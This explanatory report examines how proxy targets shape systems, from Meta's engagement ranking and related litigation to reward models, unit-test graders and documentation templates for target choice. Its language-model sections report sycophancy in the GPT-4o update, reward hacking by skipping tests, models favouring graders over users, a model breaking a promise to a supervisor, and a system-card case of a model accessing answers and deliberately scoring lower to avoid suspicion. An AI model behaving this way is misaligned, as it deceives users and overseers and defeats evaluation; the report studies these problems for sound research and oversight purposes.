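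In 2018, Facebook made its best-known attempt to move away from passive engagement and began to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions", especially exchanges between friends and family. In a test that year, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Comments can also be part of a quarrel, and in 2021 Facebook stopped giving any weight to predicted comments and shares when it ranked political posts.

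Such small effects on well-being are normal. In experiments, even large changes to ranking usually move broad measures of attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. But Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that ranking has no effect on society. The experiments change the feeds of only some users while publishers keep producing posts for everyone else, so they don't measure how ranking changes what publishers make.

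Dropping engagement altogether has greater drawbacks. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. The share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The usual feeds used quality scores as well as engagement predictions, and the chronological feeds lost much of the protection those scores gave.

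### How the target decides what gets released

A company also applies its target when it decides which features to release. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the weights in a ranking formula from the measures used to decide whether to launch a new feature, which usually come from a test of one to two weeks. Teams also have goals for six to twelve months, and the company has goals such as the number of daily users. Engineers could improve the weights and still have the change rejected at launch because people viewed fewer posts.

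Witnesses in a federal trial of Meta in Oakland, California, described this happening to a feature outside the ranking system. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist who worked on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified about "Take a Break", which suggests a ten-minute pause after a long session (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). Users had to switch the feature on, and only about 2 in 1,000 teenage users took up such tools each week. According to Volichenko, Meta considered turning Take a Break on by default but refused because of the effect on its core metrics. Several levels of leadership would have had to explain a drop in those metrics to their superiors.

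An internal Meta document, quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, shows how much a default can matter. Only 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to do it themselves, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The low use of the break reminder is therefore weak evidence that teenagers didn't want it. Still, nearly two thirds of the people whose like counts were hidden by default turned them back on, so a company can't assume that users prefer a default just because it seems healthier.

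Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who later worked as a contractor on Instagram's well-being surveys, testified that Meta put profit before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. He also criticized Meta for measuring safety by how common rule-breaking posts were, because young users reported far more harm than that figure reflected, according to Gulf Times' *Former Meta engineer resumes testimony in landmark trial* (2026). If he is right, Meta used a poor proxy for safety as well as for satisfaction, and adding the safety figure to a launch test would not have fixed the problem.

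Meta denied the states' allegations, said it stood by its efforts to protect teenagers and argued that Béjar's opinions went beyond the work he had done there. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying in its defense, but the jury never reached a verdict. On August 26, 2026, state attorneys general announced that Meta had agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The two former insiders testified under oath, but no court in that case has ruled on their testimony.

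The other cases stood as follows that summer:

- In New Mexico, a case against Meta had resulted in $942 million in damages and penalties and an order to change its platforms in the state.
- In Tennessee, a trial was still under way in mid-August, a week before the settlement.
- In California, a jury had found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health with addictive design. A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

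The proposed settlement with the states would set a hard cap on children's daily use, require pauses, block push notifications during weekday school hours and limit features such as like counts. Meta would have to accept some loss of engagement from children whatever its launch tests find. But none of the terms Ortutay lists specifies what the feeds should predict or how much each prediction should count.

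### The case for engagement data

Nearly every user produces engagement data on every visit at no extra cost, while surveys interrupt people and reach few of them. Many economists trust what people do more than what they say, since survey answers may not predict behavior and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Chatbot companies face a similar choice when they decide how much to rely on thumbs-up ratings.

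Engagement is also fairly hard to fake at scale, because each false like or reply has to come from an account that passes as a real person's. But publishers can attract real engagement with poor material. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied posts that had already drawn a lot of engagement. X now labels posts that push people to reply. According to its published description, X doesn't count predicted replies when ranking these posts, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that this rule is in force.

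Some actions are better evidence of lasting value than others. Workshop participants generally found that actions that take time, effort or intention, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, best predicted whether people would keep coming back. Coming back is only a proxy for satisfaction, since people also return out of habit. The X study gives more direct support for some kinds of engagement, because the posts people liked and reposted matched their declared values, but their replies did not. Since long replies also take effort, effort alone is not a reliable guide to how much an action should count.

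Engagement is least reliable at the top of the feed, where ranking matters most. An internal Facebook analysis in 2020 found that users considered posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2%, "bad for the world" more often than the average post, and "good for the world" less often. Selecting posts with extreme scores on a proxy creates this risk. A platform can reduce it by separately checking survey answers for its most widely seen posts, which takes far fewer responses than surveying the whole feed.

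Milli and colleagues propose keeping engagement data but giving more weight to stated preferences. The company would then have to decide how much weight to give a predicted survey answer relative to a predicted reply, and it should record why. Outsiders can find the numbers for such decisions in X's public code, but JOPR found only one change documented from start to finish, the boost for friends' posts.

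## Human approval and automatic graders as training targets for language models

Chatbot developers want helpful and honest answers, but no dataset records how helpful or honest an answer is. They can ask people which of two answers they prefer, or write a program that checks answers, and use the result as the reward in reinforcement learning. A bad proxy can do more damage here than in a social media feed, which only chooses among existing posts. A language model produces new text, so training can lead it to answers that score well for reasons nobody anticipated.

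### Training on human preferences

Language models first learn to predict text and then, usually, to imitate good sample answers. Preference training follows in three steps.

1. The model writes two answers to a prompt x, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons.
2. The developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(x, y). Its parameters shift to reduce the loss below.
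3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If two answers score 2 and 1, the reward model gives a 73% chance that a rater will pick the first. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the first and 1.31 if the rater picks the second.

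The construct Y* is whether an answer is helpful and honest, and the proxy Y is which answer a rater picked. Held-out comparisons measure only how often the reward model agrees with the raters, who may prefer a confident wrong answer if they don't know the facts.

Training can also exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a blunt one. The best-fitting scores then differ by log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. In step 3, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the standard penalty at strength β, ideal training would multiply the starting odds of the flattering answer over the blunt one by e^(0.85/β). If β is 0.1 and the two answers were equally likely at first, the odds become about 4,800 to 1, so users would almost never see the blunt answer that 30% of raters preferred.

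Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model exploiting quirks of the people who evaluate it, so that its answers look preferable without being better.

### Automatic graders

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the rater with a program. A coding task might come with unit tests, which are small checks that software does what it should. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Passing the tests is a proxy for the construct, which is software that does what the user asked for.

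Each task has its own tests, and so its own rule g for turning an outcome into a reward. A developer with 100,000 tasks has 100,000 small targets, and no reviewer can read them all.

In a common training method called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. One passing attempt solves the problem, and the other tells the testing software to skip the hard tests. Both have an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.7, so training encourages the trick as strongly as the solution.

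The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) call such failures reward hacking and compare them to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. Automatic graders such as unit tests do have an advantage over human raters, because flattery doesn't affect them. Developers can also fix a faulty test once they find it, but it is hard to stop raters from favoring answers that agree with them.

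### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, staff had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. They began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the balance between them shapes the result. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also made other changes, including to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when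 staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time. But the explanation is plausible. If it is correct, a reviewer who assessed each signal separately could have approved all of them and missed the problem.

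OpenAI checked the combined model in several ways before the release.

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the behavior was slightly off | Testers talked about tone and style and did not name sycophancy |

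Safety tests could also block a release, but they focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because thumbs ratings were part of both the reward and the trial. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on both. Using the trial to check the model is the same mistake as checking one arrest-based score against another. Only the expert testers had the job of judging the model by something other than whether users liked it.

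The testers' doubts about GPT-4o were vague, and a company that held back a release for every such doubt would release very little. OpenAI staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model. If they had recorded this risk as a known way for the new signal to fail, someone might have built a test for it, and the testers would have known what to look for.

After the rollback, OpenAI announced these changes to its review process:

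- Problems with behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Conversations with expert testers count for more in the final decision.

All of these take effect after a model has been trained. Only the first account includes a promise to change the target itself, by giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is closer to what people want than a thumbs-up, but harder to measure, and a company could easily end up using return visits instead, as social media companies do.

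### How habits spread without being rewarded

A habit can become more common in a language model whenever the answers that contain it receive more reward than average, even if the reward was meant to measure something else. Nobody at OpenAI set out to reward flattery, for example. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population.

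In a simple case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight w, which is larger for answers with a higher reward. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer. The new average of s is E[ws] / E[w], so

new average − old average = Cov(w, s) / E[w]

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user (s = 1) and half do not (s = 0). The flattering answers have a weight of 1.2 and the others 0.8. The covariance between weight and s is 0.1 and the average weight is 1, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 60% in one round. If the weights stay the same, the share reaches 88% after five rounds.

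The paper first demonstrates the effect in a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 actions for each. A hidden quality determined the reward, and the trait was related to this quality but was not part of the reward function. Traits became more common if they were positively correlated with reward and less common if they were negatively correlated with it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea to forecast training. In its approximation, the log-weight of a behavior grows in each batch by

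κη × π × Ā

where π is the share of attempts that show the behavior, Ā is their average advantage, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. A trick that appears in 1% of attempts therefore gains a tenth as much per batch as an equally profitable one that appears in 10%. It may look harmless early in training and become common later. The developers found that they could predict such changes better by combining a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning with its advantage under the reward. A reviewer who looked only at how often the starting model misbehaved would miss half of this.

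In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. They want to replace the mostly verbal arguments about why models acquire bad traits. One prediction is that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

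An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to a similar conclusion. A trick for skipping unit tests helps only in programming, but working out what the grader rewards can help on every task. Even if such reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety in the training tasks can make it dominant. Developers often add variety to stop models from learning narrow tricks, so if the prediction is right, this can encourage models to rely on a broader bad proxy, which is whatever the grader rewards.

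### Models that serve the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether models seek reward in practice. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that serves the user and one that serves the grader act identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

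The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, created a conflict by giving two copies of the same model extra training on invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other set reverses the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated

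grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the users prefer them

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. The conflict is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might infer that users share it. The researchers used training documents instead of prompt instructions because a model may recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

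*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies its method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that did not include safety training. Each checkpoint was retrained into 36 versions, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

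A second experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
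| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents give OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The late checkpoint became far more honest when it learned that the grader valued honesty, even though the documents also said that leaders wanted the task done at any cost. The 87% is close to the rate before any extra training, so training on the documents did not make an honest model lie. The same pattern appeared in a task that pressured the model to falsify reports.

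Some evidence supports the method. Models that the researchers had trained to please one party mostly showed the largest gaps in favor of that party, although the model trained to please users often did not favor them over the grader. Redwood Research had separately trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tasks. That version's grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

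It's less clear how widely the o3 result applies. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with automatic graders, and did not find the effect. This is evidence that automatic grading doesn't always lead to reward-seeking, though one failed replication on another model doesn't overturn the original finding.

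Auditing a target for reward-seeking is different from checking for a bad unit test, because a model could learn to follow the grader instead of the user even if the grader is correct on every training task. The model's behavior without a grader would then be hard to predict. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking during training, since a model might behave well in later evaluations only because it has worked out what the evaluator wants.

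Paul Christiano, who helped develop preference training while at OpenAI, sees the problem as part of a much larger danger. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also said that AI systems can recognize when people are testing them and already adjust to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

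The o3 experiments support the point about evaluators, but they do not establish a probability or date for a takeover. In an interview with Patel (2026), titled *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said better graders and fixes for reward hacking would help for the next few generations of models, but he didn't expect better targets to be enough. He thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

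### Published intentions and actual rewards

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long public documents that describe how the companies want their models to behave, which is close to the construct. Readers can't assume that the training reward matches these documents. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but the company added a reward signal that probably encouraged it, and no release test checked the model against that part of the Spec. OpenAI later acknowledged that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations.

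A specification can also be used directly in training. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI model Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. The written principles can therefore influence the training target. To judge how much, an outsider would also need to know how much weight those rankings get relative to everything else Anthropic rewards, such as success on programming tasks.

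Laboratories also publish system cards, which report on a model's abilities and risks, and recent ones contain evidence of what training has done. Højmark and colleagues cite the card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Early versions of that model also speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers. The card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

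These findings can alert a reviewer to a bad target, but they don't identify it. A reader who learns that 5% of episodes showed grader awareness still doesn't know what the graders checked or which ones caused the trouble. OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o update gives a little more detail, listing whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users as factors in the rewards. But it gives no weights and doesn't explain what the primary reward signal measures. *Beam Model Technical Report* links targets to training results more directly, by dividing the reward into components that target different principles and comparing the predicted gain on each with the gain after training.

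Companies have some reason to keep their rewards private, since competitors could copy them, but they could still show the details to an outside reviewer in confidence. Full publication is also possible, as X publishes the weights of its feed, though a few dozen weights are much easier to publish than a reward model and thousands of sets of tests.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues proposed a standard document for this purpose in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A companion policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), explains that datasheets already describe a machine learning system's data, and model cards describe its model. A Reward Report would describe what the system optimizes. The policy paper recommends that developers write one before deployment, so that the people affected can discuss the reward while there is still time to change it.

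The template has six parts. The last column of the table shows what OpenAI might have entered for the GPT-4o update.

| Part | What it covers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Owner, dates and contacts | The team responsible for the update |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the measures of success and known ways to fail | Users may give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them |
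| Institutional interface | Who is affected and how they can object | People who ask for personal advice |
| Implementation | The reward, the training environment and the data | The new signal and its weight relative to the primary one |
| Evaluation | The tests and their validity | The user trial also counts thumbs ratings, so it is not independent |
| System maintenance | When to review the system, and a log of changes | Review whenever the balance of signals changes |

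A Reward Report has a change log, unlike a document that a team writes once and files away. Developers are supposed to add an entry when they alter the system and to compare the system's effects with what they expected. For GPT-4o, a log of the combined changes would have been more useful than separate approvals, because the problem seems to have come from the combination.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample Reward Reports for a chatbot from Meta, a game-playing system from DeepMind, a film recommender and a traffic control project. These samples show that people can fill in the template, but not that a company would keep a report up to date under commercial pressure. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update do not mention a Reward Report, and the system card remains the usual public document for a new model.

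The template also works better for a reward with a few signals than for one with thousands of automatic graders. A developer could log those graders by type of task and ask reviewers to read a random sample, along with any whose pass rate suddenly jumps. The reviewers would need to see the model's attempts as well as the tests, since a trick can receive the same score as a real solution.

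## What a written record of the target should contain

Reward Reports cover reinforcement learning. For other kinds of machine learning, the main templates describe a dataset, a model or a complete service. A team can fill in any of them without explaining why it chose its target variable or what alternatives it considered.

### What the main templates ask

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones for electronic components that list operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. One of the questions is "Is there a label or target associated with each instance?" If there is, the dataset's creators have to describe it. Other questions cover why they made the dataset, how they obtained the values, and whether they checked any values that people reported or that were derived from other data.

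If the developers of Impact Pro had filled in a datasheet, they could have described their label truthfully and completely as "total medical spending in the coming year" without comparing spending with illness. Gebru and colleagues do not intend a datasheet to demonstrate construct validity, though it may contain enough information to reveal a lack of it. A careful reader could have noticed, without any prompt from the template, that a score for finding sick people was based on medical spending.

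A dataset can have many uses. A hospital's billing records might have hundreds of columns, any of which could become a label, and the people who assembled the records can't explain a choice that another team makes years later.

A model card describes one trained model, which has a definite target. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- to two-page document with nine sections, including intended use, training data and ethical considerations. In the metrics section, developers list their performance measures and answer the question "why were they selected over other measures of model performance?" The same question should also be asked about a target, but the template applies it only to measures such as error rates. The card also comes late, because it accompanies a finished model that has already passed a review of its benefits and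 risks.

Good authors may describe the target anyway. A sample card for a smile detector warns against using it to detect emotion, because "smiles were annotated based on physical appearance, and not underlying emotions". That sentence identifies the proxy, the construct and the gap between them. Another sample card, for a model that detects toxic comments, explains that the model predicts whether people will perceive a comment as toxic, and defines "toxic". Neither card mentions other labels that the developers could have used.

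*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), from IBM, presents a longer questionnaire for AI services, which may combine several models. The supplier describes the service's outputs and their intended use, justifies its performance metrics, and attaches datasheets for the training data if they exist. It must also disclose whether it built the training datasets for this purpose or repurposed them. A company that trained a health model on insurance claims would have to disclose that the data came from a payment system.

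But a supplier can complete a FactSheet while disclosing little. Arnold and colleagues accept "N/A" and "Proprietary" as valid answers to questions about the purpose and use of the service. In their sample FactSheet for a fictional fingerprint service, the whole description of the outputs is "A binary verification label," and the answer on how the supplier monitors the service for declining performance is "Proprietary."

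Google's template, *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022), comes closest to covering rejected alternatives. For several steps in preparing data, such as filling in missing values and combining fields, it includes the question "What other choices were considered?" and a request to explain why the team preferred its method. The section on annotations, which are labels added by people or software, covers the instructions, the annotators' backgrounds and measures of agreement, but not the alternatives. A team would therefore have to discuss other ways of combining columns if it had built an index of health from several of them, but would not have to discuss alternatives if it had picked the cost column.

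| Template | What is the label? | Why this one? | What were the alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Yes | No | No |
| Model card | Not directly | Only for performance measures | Only for performance measures |
| FactSheet | Through an attached datasheet | Only for performance measures | No |
| Data Card | Yes | Only for attributes such as race or gender | Only for steps such as cleaning and combining data |

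### Questions from psychology

Psychologists have had to defend their proxies for much longer, because they can't observe depression or intelligence directly. *Measurement Schmeasurement* (Flake and Fried, 2020) lists six questions that researchers should answer about any measure. The table applies them to a hospital that uses cost as its label.

| Question | What the hospital would report |
|---|---|
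| What is the construct? | What "health need" means, and whether it includes illness that no doctor has diagnosed |
| Why and how did you select the measure? | Why it preferred cost to emergency visits or nurses' ratings, and any evidence that cost reflects need |
| What measure did you use? | Which bills count, from which insurers and over which months |
| How did you turn it into a number? | Whether the label is an amount in dollars or a yes-or-no cutoff |
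| Did you modify an existing measure? | Whether it left out childbirth or capped very large bills, and whether it did so before or after collecting the data |
| Did you create a measure on the fly? | Why no existing measure would do, and whether anyone has validated the new one |

The questions about details matter because small decisions can produce very different measures. A researcher who adds up answers to a ten-item questionnaire can choose among 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 sets of items. Flake and Fried mention a laboratory task for measuring aggression that researchers scored in more than 150 ways across 130 publications. A hospital that counts chronic conditions has the same freedom. If it records only "number of conditions", someone can drop a condition from the list without contradicting the record.

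They also warn about the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two instruments measure the same thing because they have similar names. The term "risk score" could easily lead to this mistake in health care, since it can refer to the risk of death, of a hospital stay or of a large bill.

Training in measurement doesn't ensure good reporting. Flake and Fried cite a review of 433 scales from a leading psychology journal. Authors gave no source for 40% of the scales and did not state the number of items for 19%. If psychologists leave out such basic facts, data scientists are unlikely to supply them unless asked. A complete record lets other people judge whether a measure is valid, though it doesn't make the measure valid.

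### Fixing the target before training

Researchers complete part A of the two-part form in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* before they train any model. They state the research question, the outcome and how they will measure it, the features, how they will construct the training and test data, any filtering, the performance metrics, and the simpler models they will use for comparison. They can look at individual columns beforehand, for instance to find missing values, but not at how well the features predict the outcome.

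Researchers complete part B of the form after training and before the final test. They record the method and settings, whether anyone has already used the test data, and any departures from part A, which are allowed but must be disclosed. In the worked example, which predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, the researcher reports dropping sex and age from the features. Researchers would report a change of target in the same place.

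The definition of an outcome can determine whether a project looks successful. The paper describes an earlier study that predicted how often people would share a social media post. A model that predicted whether a post would reach 10 shares was almost 100% accurate, mainly because so few posts reach that number. A model that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both targets could publish the first result and omit the second without readers knowing.

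The researchers tested how six doctoral students used the form in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcomes. Two chose a question about general happiness, which had far fewer missing answers than the others. One student wanted to register two versions of the target, and several needed reminders to commit to a single plan. Another realized after seeing some results that a yes-or-no outcome would have made the model easier to train, and without the form, that student could have switched to one without leaving a record.

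The sessions show that the form can make people decide things they would otherwise leave open, but not that it leads to better targets, because there was no comparison group and the students had little time. Even after using it, three of the six said they would go back to the test data if the test result was disappointing.

Before the sessions, the students received a copy of the data in which the researchers had shuffled the outcome columns. They could see the spread of each outcome and how many answers were missing, but not which outcomes were easy to predict. This would be useful in industry too. For example, a hospital could give its analysts shuffled data while they discuss candidate targets, to guard against the drift toward predictable proxies that Guo and colleagues observed. The analysts would still need the real data later to find out whether a model can predict the target they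 chose.

Preregistration can't correct a poor choice of target, and the paper acknowledges that someone could register a model that optimizes a poor proxy. A hospital could register total cost as the outcome, follow its plan exactly and still end up with the same biased score. The form has a space for the outcome but doesn't include one for the reasons for choosing it.

### What clinical trials show

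Medicine has much more experience with fixing outcomes in advance. Before a clinical trial begins, researchers are supposed to register a primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment, such as deaths within five years. This is meant to stop them from measuring twenty things and presenting whichever improved.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. Later trials were less likely to find one. The US trial registry opened in 2000, so one explanation is that researchers could no longer pick a flattering outcome after seeing the results. But comparing two periods can't separate the effect of registration from the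 effects of other changes, such as improvements in ordinary treatment for heart disease, which make it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

Registration didn't stop researchers from changing their outcomes. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked new trials in five leading journals, all of which endorsed standards for reporting outcomes, and compared each article with the plan the researchers had filed beforehand. They found misreported outcomes in 58 of the 67 trials. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the articles left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosure, more than five of each per trial. The project did not separate primary outcomes from minor ones, so these totals overstate how often researchers replaced the main result.

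Flake and Fried cite an analysis of 89,204 registered studies, which found that researchers changed the primary outcome after registration in nearly a third of them. Some of those changes may have been harmless, for instance if the researchers made them before seeing any data.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journal a correction letter about every misreported trial and tracked the responses. If the plans had not been on file, nobody outside the trials could have known that an outcome was missing.

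People are tempted to change target variables after seeing results, just as they are with trial outcomes. But a death or a stroke matters to patients in itself, while a target variable is usually a stand-in, so changing it partway through a project may be an improvement, as with the veterinarians' definition of diabetes. Trial plans are also often public, so outsiders can check them, but a company's records are normally private. Companies would do better to copy the dated entries and later comparison used in trials than to ban changes. These practices would not catch a target that was wrong from the start, so the record also has to give reasons for the choice.

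### A sample record

The record below is for an invented hospital with a care management program. Its figures come from the audit by Obermeyer and colleagues.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Prevent sudden declines in health among patients with complex needs. |
| Decision served | Which adult primary care patients the program's nurses contact first, including patients with no visits last year. Not for setting payments or denying care. |
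| Construct | Health need, meaning how ill a patient will be over the next 12 months. |
| Target variable | The number of chronic conditions that flare up in the next 12 months. An appendix lists the conditions and codes. |
| Candidate proxies | Total cost; avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays); chronic conditions that flare up; nurses' ratings of need. |
| Known distortions by group | Total cost: Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Avoidable cost: depends partly on whether people can get routine care. Chronic conditions: leaves out undiagnosed illness, so it is probably too low for people who rarely see a doctor. Unknown: how large this gap is for patients who speak little English. |
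| Reasons for the choice | In trial models, the top 3% of patients by predicted conditions had 14.8% of all active conditions, compared with 10.5% for the top 3% by predicted cost. They accounted for less of total spending (12.1% compared with 16.5%), which is acceptable because the program does not aim to find the largest bills. Nurses have rated too few patients to train a model on their ratings. |
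| Evidence that would reverse it | By June 30, nurses will interview 300 patients and rate their need from 1 to 5. The hospital will reconsider the target if average ratings differ by half a point or more between groups with the same number of flare-ups last year. |
| Owner | The director of care management, who can stop the project. The modeling team can propose changes but not approve them. |
| Date | Version 3, March 3, 2025. |
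| Change log | January 14: chose total cost because every patient has a figure. No model results seen. February 10: changed to chronic conditions because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost. Trial model results seen. March 3: added patients with no visits last year, whom earlier versions left out. No new results seen. |

The entry on distortions covers the chosen target as well as the rejected ones, because listing only the faults of the alternatives would make the chosen target look better than it is. The entry also includes something the hospital doesn't know. People who use dataset documentation told Pushkarna and colleagues in interviews that such "known unknowns" were as important to decisions as the known facts.

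The reversal entry includes a date and a number so that someone can check whether the hospital did what it promised. A promise to "monitor for bias" would not commit it to anything. The half-point threshold is a judgment, and another hospital might reasonably choose a different figure, but it should choose it before the nurses begin. Otherwise the team can decide afterward that whatever gap it found is small enough.

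Each item in the change log records whether the team had seen model results when it made the change. This distinction comes from the preregistration form, which uses it to separate its two parts. A reviewer with little time should look first at changes made after the team saw results, though such changes can be justified. In this example, the trial models gave the hospital a good reason to drop cost as the target.

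The owner is a manager who will have to deal with the consequences, rather than a data scientist whose project depends on approval. But the manager may not understand how a change in diagnosis codes affects the labels, so the modeling team will have to explain such changes in ordinary language. A future investigator will also need these explanations.

Some of these entries are much harder to write than others. Google's teams had the most trouble with questions about reasons and assumptions, because they had to put into words things they knew but had never stated, though the answers were useful for judging risks. The teams also found it easier to document new datasets than old ones, often because people had forgotten the details of earlier versions. A hospital that puts off its target record until the model is ready may find that nobody remembers why it rejected nurses' ratings.

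### Evidence that documentation helps

Pushkarna and colleagues worked with 12 teams on 22 Data Cards, and one of their two case studies is relevant to choosing a label. A team had assembled Wikipedia biographies to test how translation software handles gender. The dataset did not record each person's gender, so the team had to infer it. In discussions about the card, experts pointed out that gender was difficult to establish from such data. The team then agreed to label *perceived* gender, based on gendered words in the text, and to label biographies of groups "neutral".

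The team ended up with a narrower label that the text could support. The documentation took about 20 hours, and rethinking the design took longer. But the team wrote the card after building the dataset, and said some of the feedback would have been useful at the design stage. For a target variable, getting feedback at that stage means starting the record before the main training run.

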